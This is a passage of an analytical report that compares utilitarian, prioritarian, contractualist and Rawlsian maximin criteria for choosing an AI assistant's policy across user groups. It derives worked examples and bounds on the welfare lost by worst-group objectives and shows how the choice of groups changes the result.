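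Rawls also argued that people in the original position must agree in good faith, accepting only principles they could willingly live by wherever they ended up. He thought this would be very hard for the worst off in a utilitarian society, who would know that they had less over their whole lives so that luckier people could have more. Restricted utility would reduce the strain, but he still expected the poorest to become resentful and withdraw from public life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites their low political participation in modern welfare states, though that could have many other causes. The argument is also weaker for a product that people can stop using than for the basic institutions of their society.

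Better-off people make sacrifices under the difference principle, so the argument might seem to protect them too. *When utilitarianism dominates justice as fairness* (Chung, 2022) quotes Rawls's reply that they are "already compensated, as it were," by advantages to which nobody had a prior claim. This explains why a rich person might accept higher taxes, but it does less to explain why the majority should accept policy D, which takes away nearly all the benefit they were getting.

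Chung mainly argues that utilitarianism sometimes leaves no losers to compensate. In his economic model, if people's productive abilities differ enough, everyone has higher well-being under utilitarianism than under Rawls's principles. People in the original position could then choose utilitarianism without settling any question about probability or risk. This can happen only because Rawls's principles do not directly maximise the well-being of the worst off. If they did, and the same arrangements were available, no alternative could make everyone better off, because the well-being of the worst off would already be as high as possible. A worst-group objective measured in utility therefore avoids Chung's objection, although adopting it means giving up Rawls's reasons for preferring primary goods.

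### Extra weight without absolute priority

Many philosophers who want to help the worst off reject both maximin and utilitarianism. Parfit (1995), in *Equality or Priority?*, discusses Thomas Nagel's example of a parent with one healthy, happy child and another with a painful disability. The family can move to a suburb where the first child would flourish or to a city where the second could get special treatment. The first child would gain substantially more from the suburb than the second would from the city. In the passage Parfit quotes, Nagel says that helping the second child is more urgent, but that other considerations could outweigh that urgency.

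One explanation is that inequality is bad in itself. Parfit objected that levelling down would then be an improvement in one respect, even when it helps nobody. For example, the inequality would disappear if the healthy child became as ill as the other. Egalitarians can reply that the change would still be worse overall. Parfit (2012) found this reply insufficient, because it can be implausible to count such a change as an improvement even in one respect.

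Prioritarians avoid the objection. They hold that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, whatever other people have. In place of average welfare, they maximise:

V(π) = p₁f(U₁(π)) + p₂f(U₂(π)) + … + pₖf(Uₖ(π))

Here f is a function that always rises with utility, but more and more slowly. Prioritarians therefore give a unit of utility less weight when it goes to someone better off. This is separate from the idea that money is worth less to the rich, which the utilities already reflect.

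Suppose f is the square root. Raising the first child from 0.60 to 0.80 in the suburb would have a prioritarian value of 0.12, and raising the second child from 0.10 to 0.25 in the city would have a value of 0.18. The family should therefore move to the city, even though the gain in utility is smaller there. The same function still favours the mathematician in Harsanyi's example, although it reduces the mathematician's advantage over the person receiving remedial training from 30 times to about 16 times.

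#### Many small gains

Giving extra weight to one person's large loss raises the number of small gains needed to outweigh it, but some number is always enough. In the earlier example, one person loses 0.90 so that others can gain 0.01 each. If the loser's utility counts ten times as much, the gains outweigh the loss once more than 900 people benefit. Chung notes that prioritarianism is open to the same basic objection as utilitarianism here, because both allow one group's gains to outweigh another's losses.

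Contractualists object to adding up different people's gains and losses. T. M. Scanlon, for example, holds that people should follow rules that nobody could reasonably reject. On a common version of this view, each person can object only on their own behalf, so a thousand people who would each gain 0.01 have no stronger objection than one of them would have alone. The person who would lose 0.90 has by far the strongest objection, however many others would benefit.

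This reasoning often does not support maximin, though it sounds like an argument for it. In the mild city case, each minority user is 0.20 worse off under A than under B, while each majority user is 0.08 worse off under B than under A, so comparing individual complaints favours B. In the severe case, a minority user loses 0.02 under C, while a majority user loses 0.78 under D. The majority user has the stronger complaint unless a loss to the worse-off person counts more than 39 times as much. A contractualist can therefore reject both average welfare and the worst-group objective, choosing B in the mild case and C in the severe one.

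Refusing to add up complaints creates its own problem, because it can require a million people to lose 0.19 each to spare one person a loss of 0.20, even if they all start equally well off.

### Taking risks for a stranger

In *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, Buchak (2017) tries to derive how much extra weight the worse off should get, based on how people should take risks for others. She accepts Harsanyi's assumption that people in the original position have an equal chance of being anyone, but rejects his assumption that they must maximise expected utility.

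Buchak's alternative, risk-weighted expected utility, starts from the worst possible outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the probability p of getting at least that much. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = 0 for every p below 1, the result is maximin. A cautious person might use r(p) = p², which gives an improvement with an 80% chance a weight of 0.64 and one with a 30% chance a weight of 0.09.

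The same calculation can rank social policies, with shares of the population in place of chances. In Buchak's example, policy X leaves 20% of people with a utility of 1, 50% with 4, 29% with 6 and 1% with 7. Policy Y gives everyone 4. The average under X is 4.01, so a utilitarian slightly prefers it. With r(p) = p², X is worth much less:

1 + 0.64 × 3 + 0.09 × 2 + 0.0001 × 1 = 3.10

Y is still worth 4, so it ranks clearly higher under the cautious rule. This rule gives people extra weight for being worse off than others, whereas the prioritarian formula gives them extra weight for having low utility in absolute terms. Buchak does not regard inequality as bad in itself, and calls her view relative prioritarianism.

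To explain why society should be cautious, Buchak imagines treating an acquaintance's shoulder injury, which is equally likely to be a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would greatly relieve a spasm but cause intense pain in a pulled muscle, while ice would help a pulled muscle a little and do nothing for a spasm. People might reasonably choose either for themselves, but Buchak thinks they should choose ice for someone whose attitude to risk they don't know. More generally, she thinks they should use the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. This principle stops short of maximin because some caution is unreasonable, such as never leaving home for fear of an accident.

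Buchak gives a more moderate version of Rawls's point about what people can accept. She agrees that the worse off are owed a stronger justification for their losses, but thinks that everyone is owed some justification. Better-off people could fairly easily accept losing 20 units so that others gain 10, but they might not accept losing 2,000 for the same benefit.

The shoulder example is persuasive, but it doesn't determine the function r, because people who agree to choose ice may still disagree about how cautious a reasonable person can be. In *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023), Buchak argues that this kind of caution is a better basis for the difference principle than pessimism about unknown probabilities. That fits Rawls's later view that the lack of probabilities was not the main issue.

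### Would people behind the veil choose these principles?

Gustafsson (2018), in *The Difference Principle Would Not Be Chosen behind the Veil of Ignorance*, argues that people would reject Rawls's principle even if they did not know their chances of being any particular person. Suppose one social system gives Alice 5 and Bob 1, or Alice 1 and Bob 5, with equal probability. Another gives both 2 for certain. The first system always leaves someone with 1, so a principle based on the worst-off person in each final outcome favours the second. But Alice and Bob can each expect 3 under the first system and only 2 under the second, so people behind the veil would expect to do worse under that principle, whoever they turn out to be.

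Rawls preferred to compare people's expectations, and Gustafsson argues against that version separately. The distinction also matters for AI systems. The worst-group objective in this report averages each group's utility over all situations and then takes the lowest average, so it would select the first system if Alice and Bob were groups. An objective based on the worst-served group in each situation separately would select the second, which would leave both groups worse off on average.

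Buchak's rule has a similar difficulty. In *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance*, Nebel (2020) considers two people, Cat and Dan, and two policies whose results depend on an event with a 50% chance of happening.

| Policy | If the event happens: Cat, Dan | If it does not: Cat, Dan |
|---|---|---|
| First | 32, 32 | 56, 24 |
| Second | 32, 28 | 60, 32 |

Suppose everyone gives three-quarters of the weight to the worse of two possibilities. Cat then values the first policy at 38 and the second at 39, and Dan values them at 26 and 29, so both prefer the second. If society gives three-quarters of the weight first to the worse-off person in each result and then to the worse result, it values the first policy at 32 and the second at 31.5. It therefore chooses the first policy, even though both people prefer the second.

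Society could avoid this by calculating each person's prospects first, but Nebel argues that it would then sometimes choose policies that are certain to produce worse distributions. Average welfare has neither problem, because averaging over people and then over events gives the same result as averaging in the reverse order. This is an advantage for Harsanyi's standard, but it is less clear that it outweighs the intuition that the worse off deserve more.

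Rawls's defenders object to Buchak on different grounds. Weithman (2025), in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, points out that her calculation requires people to know how large each social class would be under every principle they consider. Those sizes would depend on facts such as which jobs people want and how much they mind having less than their neighbours. Buchak replies that even if nobody can know class sizes in practice, such knowledge would not tempt people to favour themselves, so there is no moral reason to exclude it. Weithman answers that impartiality is not enough, because basic principles of justice should apply to people simply as moral persons and not depend on the circumstances of a particular society.

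Weithman allows that Buchak's rule may suit other questions of distribution. A city choosing how its assistant should write is not choosing basic principles of justice, and it can count its users. His objection therefore gives the city no reason to avoid the rule.

These disagreements support Moehler's claim that Rawls and Harsanyi were modelling different moral ideals. Moehler concludes that neither side wins the dispute, and that it mainly clarifies the assumptions each result requires. Chung describes another variation, in which Stefansson assumes that people behind the veil dislike unknown odds and arrives at a form of egalitarianism. The original position can show what follows from an attitude to risk, but people still need a moral reason for choosing that attitude.

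### When average welfare is the approximation

If the worse off deserve some extra weight, average welfare only approximates the correct standard. In the mild city case, moving from A to B is an improvement if each unit for the minority counts more than 1.6 times as much as a unit for the majority, which is the majority's total loss divided by the minority's total gain. In the severe case, the same calculation shows that moving from C to D is an improvement only if the minority's units count more than 156 times as much. Anyone whose weight lies between 1.6 and 156 should therefore choose B and C, whereas average welfare favors A in the mild case and the worst-group objective favors D in the severe one.

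Buchak's illustrative function, r(p) = p², gives the minority's units 2.25 times as much weight in these cases. It allows a comparison of the two errors:

| Case | Better policy | Value | Other policy | Value | Objective that errs | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | B | 0.813 | A | 0.792 | Average welfare | 0.021 |
| Severe | C | 0.612 | D | 0.120 | Worst-group | 0.492 |

If 99% of situations are mild and 1% are severe, the average-welfare objective loses about 0.021 per situation by this standard, and the worst-group objective loses about 0.005. The worst-group objective is then the better approximation in typical use, but it still fails badly in the rare severe situations.

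Maximising average welfare can lead to larger errors than this. Suppose one policy gives half the users 1 and the other half 0, while another gives everyone 0.49. The first policy has the higher average, 0.50 to 0.49, but the two are worth 0.25 and 0.49 under the p² standard, so choosing the first means a loss of 0.24.

With utilities between 0 and 1, that is almost the largest loss possible under this standard. A policy's p² value is never above its average welfare and never more than 0.25 below it, because p − p² is at most 0.25. The policy with the highest average welfare is therefore at most 0.25 worse than the best policy. Maximizing the worst-group objective has no such limit. It would mean choosing a policy that gives everyone 0.01 over one that gives 99.9% of users 1 and the rest 0, a loss of nearly 1.

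The maximum error from using average welfare depends on how much extra weight the worse off deserve. With the much more cautious function r(p) = p¹⁰, it rises to about 0.70. Even with that function, C scores higher than D, 0.19 to 0.12.

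## Under what conditions do the two objectives choose nearly the same policy?

Harsanyi accepted maximin when it lowers average welfare only slightly, but he did not work out when that happens. Some conditions make both objectives select the same policy, while others only limit the welfare loss. Here, A is the policy with the highest average welfare and B is the policy that is best for the worst-off group, as in the mild version of the city's case. In the severe version, these policies are C and D, respectively.

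### When everyone gains from the same changes

Arrow pointed out that maximin and the sum of utilities agree if everyone's satisfaction rises together. In that case, one of any two policies is at least as good as the other for every group, so the groups can agree on a single ranking. The policy at the top gives each group the most it can get, so no other policy can have a higher average or a higher minimum. For this to hold, the groups need to agree only about the top policy.

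The interests of different groups often coincide over only part of the range of possible policies. For example, cutting a very high income tax can raise more money for the poor, so both objectives support it. Once the tax is below the rate that raises the most money, further cuts help the rich at the expense of the poor.

The same thing happens when a developer improves an AI system. Fixing a bug that garbles the opening hours of public offices helps every user of the city's assistant. Once the city has made all improvements of this kind, any further change that helps one of the two groups must hurt the other. If the city tested twenty versions and the two groups' scores rose and fell together across most of them, this would be weak evidence that the objectives agree. The bad versions could account for most of the correlation, while the city is choosing among the few best.

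The two objectives can choose different policies even when the groups' interests nearly coincide. In the severe case, C is the best policy for the majority and gives the minority only 0.02 less than the most it can get. The worst-group objective still selects D, which gives the minority that extra 0.02, because the objective does not count the 0.78 that each majority user loses.

### When each group can have its own policy

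The two objectives also lead to the same policy when the system can treat each group differently without making the others worse off, as in the city's case. A policy that gives every group its best achievable outcome maximises both the average and the minimum.

Other policies may tie with that one under the worst-group objective. In the severe case, the minority cannot get more than 0.12 even with a policy of its own. If it gets 0.12, the worst-group score is 0.12 whether the majority gets 0.90 or 0.12. Leximin breaks the tie in favour of 0.90, but a developer who looks only at the worst group's score has no reason to prefer that policy.

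Separation also has to be nearly perfect. Suppose the city's assistant misclassifies 1% of each kind of user. If it follows A for users it classifies as fluent and B for the rest, the majority gets 0.899, the minority gets 0.798, and average welfare is 0.879. The worst-group objective instead selects B for everyone, because the minority would then get 0.80. That choice lowers average welfare by 0.063 to spare the minority a loss of 0.002. The drop is more than twice the 0.024 lost when the assistant cannot tell its users apart at all, because guessing raises the average welfare the city could reach without changing the worst-group choice.

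### The weights behind a worst-group choice

When groups must share a policy, the welfare loss from the worst-group choice depends on how far that choice departs from counting everyone equally. Supporting weights measure this departure. They are group weights, adding up to 1, under which the worst-group choice has the highest weighted average welfare of all the available policies.

Such weights exist whenever the achievable utilities form a convex set. Each policy is a point whose coordinates are the groups' utilities, and the set is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Randomising between policies makes the set convex. If the assistant follows policy A in 30% of conversations and policy B in the rest, each group's utility lies 30% of the way from its value under B to its value under A.

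The existence of the weights follows in a few steps:

- Let m be the worst-off group's utility under B. No achievable point gives every group more than m, or B would not be the worst-group-best policy.
- The points that would give every group more than m also form a convex set. A flat boundary can always separate two convex sets that do not overlap.
- That boundary supplies weights w under which no achievable policy has a weighted average above m. None of the weights can be negative, because the points beyond the boundary include ones with arbitrarily high utility for any group.
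- B gives every group at least m, so its weighted average is at least m. No policy can beat it under these weights.

Now let p stand for the groups' population shares and u(A) and u(B) for their utilities under the two policies. A dot means multiplying group by group and adding up the results. The welfare loss is then:

W(A) − W(B) = p·(u(A) − u(B)) = (p − w)·(u(A) − u(B)) + w·(u(A) − u(B))

The last term is zero or negative, because B does at least as well as A under the weights w. Dropping it leaves a limit on the loss:

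W(A) − W(B) ≤ (p − w)·(u(A) − u(B))

In the mild case, B has the higher weighted average as long as the majority's weight is no more than 0.714. At exactly that weight, A and B tie, so the term dropped from the equation is zero and the limit equals the loss. The weights are (0.714, 0.286), compared with population shares of (0.80, 0.20). Moving from B to A changes the two groups' utilities by 0.08 and −0.20, so the loss is:

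0.086 × 0.08 + (−0.086) × (−0.20) = 0.024

In the severe case, C and D tie at weights of (0.025, 0.975), and the same calculation gives 0.775 × 0.78 + 0.775 × 0.02 = 0.62. Relative to the population shares, the weights in the two cases make the minority's units count 1.6 and 156 times as much as the majority's. These are the thresholds found earlier for preferring B and D.

Several sets of weights can support the same policy, and some give a looser limit than others. In the mild case, putting all the weight on the minority also makes B the best policy, but the limit is then 0.224, more than nine times the true loss. A developer should use the supporting weights that give the lowest limit.

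With two groups, the loss is at most the difference between the majority's share and its supporting weight, multiplied by how much more the majority gains than the minority when moving from B to A. With more groups, the loss is at most half the total absolute difference between p and w, multiplied by the gap between the largest and smallest group gains. The loss is therefore small if the supporting weights are close to the population shares, or if every group gains about the same amount from the move.

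Some training methods search for weights of this kind directly. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows how to turn the maximin problem for a system with several rewards, one for each objective, into a search over weights. For any set of weights, the method finds the highest weighted reward a policy can earn, and it searches for the weights that make this value as low as possible. The value is a convex function of the weights, so any local minimum is also a global minimum.

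In the severe case, for example, C scores 0.10 + 0.80v and D scores 0.12, where v is the majority's weight. The higher of the two scores is 0.12 when v is at most 0.025 and more than 0.12 when v is larger. Its lowest value is therefore 0.12, which is also the best the worst-off group can do.

#### When two language versions compete for work

The limit is less exact when a developer can vary a policy smoothly. Suppose the city has a fixed amount of editing work to divide between two language versions of its assistant, and each group's utility is the square root of the fraction its version receives. The worst-group objective splits the work evenly and gives both groups 0.707. Average welfare is highest, at 0.825, when 94% of the work goes into the majority's version, which gives the majority 0.970 and the minority 0.243. The supporting weights for the even split are one half each, so the limit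 on the loss is 0.218, while the actual loss is 0.118.

Both versions have the same diminishing returns here, yet the worst-group objective gives up 14% of average welfare because an hour spent on the majority's version reaches four times as many people. Diminishing returns lead the two objectives to similar policies much more readily when each unit of a resource goes to one person, as with money.

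#### When randomising is impossible

If the set of achievable utilities is not convex, there may be no weights for which the maximin choice also maximizes the weighted average of utilities. *The Price of Fairness* (Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis, 2011) gives an example with two people. A decision maker can give everything to one person, for utilities of 1 and 0, or split the resources, which gives both a very small utility. If that utility is 0.01, maximin selects the split, and total utility is 98% lower than if one person got everything. No weights make the split optimal, because one of the two people must have a weight of at least one half, and giving that person everything produces a weighted average of at least 0.5, compared with 0.01 for the split.

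Tossing a coin to decide who gets everything would solve the problem, since each person would then get 0.5 on average. A language model already samples its replies at random, so it can easily mix policies. People may be less willing to accept a moderation rule that bans a post on some days and allows it on others.

### A check that needs only the average-best policy

A developer who has trained a system for average welfare may not know what B would look like. There is still a limit on the loss from switching to it:

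W(A) − W(B) ≤ W(A) − M(A)

The average utility under B, W(B), is at least the worst group's utility under B, M(B), because an average is never below the smallest number in it. M(B) is at least M(A), because B maximizes the worst group's utility. So W(B) is at least M(A), which means that W(A) − W(B) is at most W(A) − M(A). The proof does not require a convex set.

In the severe case, the gap between average welfare and the worst group's utility under C is 0.74 − 0.10 = 0.64, close to the true loss of 0.62. In the mild case, the gap is 0.84 − 0.60 = 0.24, ten times the true loss. The check is loose in the mild case because B raises the minority's utility by 0.20. A large gap may therefore mean only that there is a lot of room to help the worst-off group, not that the worst-group objective would greatly reduce average welfare.

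A small gap is more informative. Someone who puts the worst-off group first would measure the harm of choosing A by what that group loses, M(B) − M(A). Adding this to the welfare loss gives:

[W(A) − W(B)] + [M(B) − M(A)] = [W(A) − M(A)] − [W(B) − M(B)]

The final bracket cannot be negative, so the two losses add up to at most the gap under A. If the gap is 0.03, choosing B instead of A lowers average welfare by at most 0.03, and choosing A instead of B lowers the worst-off group's utility by at most 0.03. A utilitarian and a follower of Rawls would then have little reason to disagree about which policy to choose. To apply this bound, the developer needs a good estimate of the worst-off group's utility, which is hard to get if the group has few users.

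### When extra resources soon stop helping

Arrow called maximin a limiting case of average utility, and the proof shows which version of maximin this supports. Suppose people receive different amounts of something useful, such as income, and everyone's utility from an amount x is −x^(−a), where a is a positive number. Utility rises with x, but each additional unit adds less than the one before. The higher a is, the faster this added benefit shrinks and the less willing people are to gamble.

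To compare policies on a familiar scale, convert each one's average utility back into an amount. If xᵢ is what group i receives, the amount that would be equally good if everyone received it is:

E = (p₁x₁^(−a) + p₂x₂^(−a) + … + pₖxₖ^(−a))^(−1/a)

Let m be the smallest of the amounts and q the population share of the group that receives it. The sum in brackets is at least q·m^(−a), which is that group's own term. It is at most m^(−a), which it would reach if everyone received m. Raising everything to the power −1/a reverses the inequalities:

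m ≤ E ≤ m × q^(−1/a)

As a grows, q^(−1/a) approaches 1, so E approaches m. Ranking policies by average utility therefore gets closer to ranking them by the smallest amount anyone receives. Engineers call this family of objectives α-fairness, with α = a + 1.

The city's case shows how large *a* has to be. Suppose the figures for policies A to D measure how much useful information people receive, not their utility. For each policy, the table gives the amount that would be just as good if everyone received it.

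| Value of a | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.840 | 0.816 | 0.740 | 0.120 |
| 1 | 0.818 | 0.816 | 0.346 | 0.120 |
| 2 | 0.805 | 0.816 | 0.218 | 0.120 |
| 10 | 0.700 | 0.816 | 0.117 | 0.120 |
| Limit (maximin) | 0.600 | 0.800 | 0.100 | 0.120 |

B overtakes A when a is about 1.2, but D does not overtake C until a is about 8.8. When a is 8.8, a little extra information is worth more than two billion times as much to someone who has 0.10 as to someone who has 0.90. For comparison, a is 1 for the moderate preference for equality in Stern's tax model.

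The same inequalities limit the loss from using maximin. If s is the smallest group's share of the population, maximising the smallest amount achieves at least s^(1/a) of the highest possible E. When a = 10, this minimum is 85% if the smallest group is 20% of the population, but only 63% if it is 1%. Guaranteeing 95% with a 1% group requires an a of about 90. Maximin over resources is therefore a safe approximation for any set of policies only if people's needs are almost completely satisfied after a certain point, or if no group is very small.

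This argument does not apply to utilities like Harsanyi's, which already reflect people's attitudes to risk. A person who dreads ending up with 0.10 assigns that outcome a very low utility, and applying another steep function to that utility would count the same caution twice. Doing so requires a separate moral reason, such as the prioritarian one.

An AI developer therefore needs to know what a score represents. Reward models learn from choices between answers rather than gambles, so their scores may leave out people's attitudes to risk. But diminishing returns do not justify maximin for every measure that is not a utility, because some measures do not have them. For example, if each correct answer is worth the same to a user, raising accuracy from 90% to 91% helps as much as raising it from 60% to 61%.

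### How large can the loss be?

Bertsimas and colleagues looked for the largest loss that max-min fairness can cause, given only a few general facts about the utilities. This loss, called the price of fairness, is the share of total utility that a decision maker gives up by choosing the fair policy over the one with the highest total. They had in mind problems such as air traffic, where schedules that minimise the total cost of flight delays have mostly gone unused, apparently because some airlines would lose by them.

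Their simplest result assumes a convex set of achievable utilities and n players who could each reach the same maximum, say 1, if the policy favoured them alone. It can be derived from the supporting weights. Let φ be the highest utility that all the players can have at once. The fair policy gives each player at least φ, so its total is at least nφ. Under the supporting weights, no policy has a weighted average above φ. Since some policy gives any chosen player 1, no player's weight can exceed φ.

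Now consider how far the players fall short of their maximum under any policy. Their weighted average shortfall is at least 1 − φ. Because no weight is above φ, their total shortfall is at least (1 − φ)/φ. The highest possible total is therefore n − (1 − φ)/φ, or n + 1 − 1/φ, and the fair policy keeps at least this fraction of it:

nφ / (n + 1 − 1/φ)

The fraction is smallest when φ = 2/(n + 1), where it equals 4n/(n + 1)². So the price of fairness is at most:

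1 − 4n/(n + 1)² = ((n − 1)/(n + 1))²

For two players, this is 1/9, or 11%. For ten, it is 81/121, or 67%, and for a hundred, it is 96%.

Some problems reach these figures, so they are not just cautious estimates. Suppose that fully serving each of five players takes a tenth of the budget, and fully serving each of five others takes all of it. The highest total is 5.5, achieved by fully serving the first five and spending the remaining half of the budget on one of the others. Max-min fairness gives everyone 2/11, for a total of 1.82, a loss of 67%. Bertsimas and colleagues found the same pattern in a communication network where some messages use one link and others use every link.

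#### Unequal maxima and unequal groups

Players often have different maxima. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* (Cao, Ding and Granot, 2023) derives the largest possible loss for any combination of maxima. This loss tends to be higher when the maxima differ more, and it approaches 1 − 1/n for n players (50% for two, 90% for ten) when one player could gain far more than all the others.

The loss cannot go any higher because the decision maker could follow each player's favourite policy 1/n of the time, which would give everyone at least 1/n of their maximum. Max-min fairness must do at least as well for the player who gets the smallest fraction of their maximum, so its total is at least 1/n of the sum of the maxima. No policy's total can exceed that sum, so max-min fairness achieves at least 1/n of the highest possible total.

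The result for unequal maximum utilities also applies to groups of different sizes. The price of fairness counts each player once, whereas average welfare weights each group by its population share, so multiplying each group's utility by its share converts one measure into the other. If two groups make up 80% and 20% of the population and each could reach a utility of 1, Cao and colleagues' formula gives a largest loss of 37.5%. This loss occurs when the groups compete directly, so that one group loses whatever utility the other gains. Serving only the majority then produces an average utility of 0.80, while giving both groups equal utility produces 0.50.

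The severe case has only two groups, and its utilities form a convex set if the city can randomise between policies, yet average welfare is 84% lower under D than under C. This does not contradict the 50% ceiling because both papers use a different fairness rule from the worst-group objective, one that divides each player's utility by that player's own maximum before taking the smallest. The minority can get at most 0.12 under the city's two policies, so C gives it 83% of its maximum, while D gives the majority only 13% of its own. The scaled rule would use C about 84% of the time and D otherwise, and average welfare would fall by 0.10 instead of 0.62.

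Without scaling, the loss in average welfare can get arbitrarily close to 100%. If C gave the minority 0.010 and D gave everyone 0.012, the worst-group objective would still select D and would lose 98% of average welfare. Scaling prevents this, but it treats a group as well served when it gets nearly all that the available policies can offer it, even if that is very little. In some uses, the original units also matter. Cao and colleagues mention organ transplants, where planners measure benefits in quality-adjusted life years. Scaling these benefits would count half of a possible two-year gain the same as half of a possible twenty-year gain.

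Percentages also need a meaningful zero, which rewards from the Bradley–Terry model lack. The same welfare loss could be 5% or 50% of the total depending on where the developer sets zero. A developer with such rewards can't use the price of fairness, but can use the limits based on supporting weights or on the gap under A, because those limits involve only differences.

### Do differences between people average out?

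The ceilings give the loss in the worst case that their assumptions allow. *Asymptotic Max-Min Fair Allocation with Random Utilities* (Glazner and Leshem, 2026) proves that the loss can disappear in large markets where people's tastes differ only by chance. In its model, each item goes to one person, and every person's value for every item is an independent random draw from the same distribution.

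Suppose two people share thousands of items, and neither tends to value items more than the other does. Giving each item to whoever values it more produces the highest total. Each person then gets about half the items and a similar total value, so this allocation is also nearly the best one for the worse-off person. For any fixed number of people, the price of fairness (the fraction of total value lost by maximizing the worst-off person's value instead) approaches zero as the number of items grows, provided the values have a finite mean and variance.

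Glazner and Leshem also give a limit on how far the result can be off with a finite number of items. They measure the deviation between the most that the worse-off person can get and half the expected highest total. If two people's values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and there are 10,000 items, the chance of a deviation of more than 10% is at most 2.6% by their formula.

The case in which people and items increase together is less obvious, because each person gets only a few items. If each person gets one item, the problem is to pair everyone with an item they value above some level. Results on random networks show that this is almost always possible in a market of N people if each person has slightly more than a ln N / N chance of valuing any given item that highly. The worst-off person can therefore get an item from roughly the top ln N / N of the distribution. If each item went to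 the person who valued it most, its value would typically be in about the top 1/N.

These two levels become relatively close in large markets, and the price of fairness approaches zero, if the distribution has a maximum or a tail light enough that extremely high values are very rare. The proof also covers any fixed whole number of items per person. It does not cover heavy-tailed distributions, where a few enormous values can make up much of the total, so missing one of them lowers it substantially.

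Convergence can be very slow. For an exponential distribution, the two levels are about ln N − ln ln N and ln N, so the lower level is 72% of the higher with a thousand people and 81% with a million. For values spread evenly between 0 and 1, the ratio is above 99% with a thousand people. These ratios limit what the proof can guarantee, and the actual loss may be smaller.

The groups that matter for a worst-group objective rarely differ only by chance. Suppose two people share a very large number of items. The first person's values for the items are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the second's between 0 and 0.1. The highest total is about 0.502 per item, and nearly all of it goes to the first person. Making the worse-off person as well off as possible requires giving about 93% of the items to the second person, which leaves each person with about 0.05 per item. This lowers the total by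 80%, and adding more items does not reduce the loss, because the second person still values them less on average.

The result is weaker still when people share a policy. In these markets, each item goes to one person and each value is independent of the rest. A change to a chatbot affects everyone who uses it, often in the same way for members of the same group. Glazner and Leshem leave to future research the cases where values are dependent or follow different distributions for different people.

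If an assistant covers thousands of topics and chance determines which group each answer suits better, the groups' average utilities will be nearly equal. The gap between average welfare and the worst group's utility will then be small, and so will the welfare loss. But users who struggle with the city's main language are at a disadvantage on every topic, so their losses don't average out as the assistant answers more questions.

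## How does the choice of groups change the answer?

People who struggle with the city's main language get worse answers on every topic, but the worst-group objective reflects this only if the city treats them as a group. The objective is the lowest group average, so it equals average welfare if everyone is in one group, and the welfare of the worst-off person (individual maximin) if each person is a separate group.

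Splitting a group can never raise a policy's score, which is the lowest group mean. The group's mean is a weighted average of the means of its parts, so at least one part has a mean no higher than the whole group's. Since this holds for every policy, the best score any policy can reach cannot rise either.

### The same people, grouped differently

Splitting a group can lower some policies' scores more than others, and so change which policy scores highest. Suppose policy B uses diagrams as well as plain wording, and 5% of the city's users are fluent readers who rely on screen readers, which read text aloud but cannot describe the diagrams. The figures for fluent readers as a whole, and for everyone else, are the same as before.

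| Users | Share | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent, no screen reader | 75% | 0.90 | 0.848 |
| Fluent, screen reader | 5% | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Not fluent | 20% | 0.60 | 0.80 |

The city's choice now depends on how it divides these users:

| Groups | Worst group under A | Worst group under B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone together | 0.84 | 0.816 | A |
| Districts with the same mix of users | 0.84 | 0.816 | A |
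| Fluent and not fluent | 0.60 | 0.80 | B |
| All three kinds of user | 0.60 | 0.40 | A |

Averaged over people, welfare is 0.84 under A and 0.816 under B however the city draws the groups. *Welfare-Centric Clustering* (Zhang, Esmaeili and Morgenstern, 2025) uses a "utilitarian" objective that instead gives every group equal weight, as Zhong and colleagues' does, so it depends on the grouping. Equal weights favoured B with two language groups, but with all three groups they favour A, by 0.80 to 0.68.

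When every district has the same mix of users, the worst-group objective agrees with average welfare because a person's district gives no clue to how well the assistant serves them. In *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation*, Jacobsen and Kohli (2026) make a similar point about aid programmes that target whole areas. Inequality between areas is high when a person's location predicts their welfare well. If the districts had different mixes, the objective would select B only if the share of non-fluent users in some district passed the earlier threshold of about 29%.

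*Metric Distortion under Group-Fair Objectives* (Amanatidis, Anshelevich and colleagues, 2024) shows how much the grouping alone can matter. In one version of its example, 110 people stand along a line, with 10 at position 0, 90 at position 2 and 10 at position 4. They must share a facility at either 1 or 3, and each person wants it as close as possible. The average distance is the same for both sites. Suppose the ten people at 4 form one group, and each of ten other groups contains one person from 0 and nine from 2. The worst-off group's average distance is then 3 if the facility is at 1, but only 1.2 if it is at 3. If the ten people at 0 formed a group instead, the two figures would swap.

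They also prove that someone who does not know the groups can limit the damage by choosing the option with the lowest average distance from everyone. For any grouping, the worst group's average distance from that option is at most three times the lowest achievable. Call this option w and the option that is best for the worst group o. At least one group must be at least as close to w as to o on average, or o would have the lower overall average. The distance between w and o is therefore at most twice that group's average distance from o. Any group's average distance from w is at most its average distance from o plus the distance between w and o, which gives the factor of three.

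The proof requires costs that behave like distances, and the guarantee holds in only one direction. Suppose 99% of people are at 0, a group made up of the other 1% is at 1, and the facility can be placed at 0 or 0.5. Minimizing the worst-group cost puts the facility at 0.5, which halves the small group's cost but raises the average cost from 0.01 to 0.5.

### Badly served people in well-served groups

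A group's mean can hide its worst-off members. Suppose 95% of one group have a utility of 0.90 and the other 5% have 0.05, while everyone in a second group has 0.60. The first group's mean is about 0.86, so optimizing the worst-group objective directs all effort to the second group. In *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024) criticize the objective for this reason. They argue that maximin is usually a principle about individuals, and that replacing "individual" with "group" and "utility" with "average utility" produces a rule that can ignore the people maximin is meant to help.

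They propose measuring the average utility of the worst-off 5% of people instead. They prefer this to measuring only the single worst-off person, who might be an outlier. They consider groups in a separate step, checking whether the remaining disadvantage falls more heavily on some than others. For example, members of every group should be about equally likely to be in the worst-off 5%.

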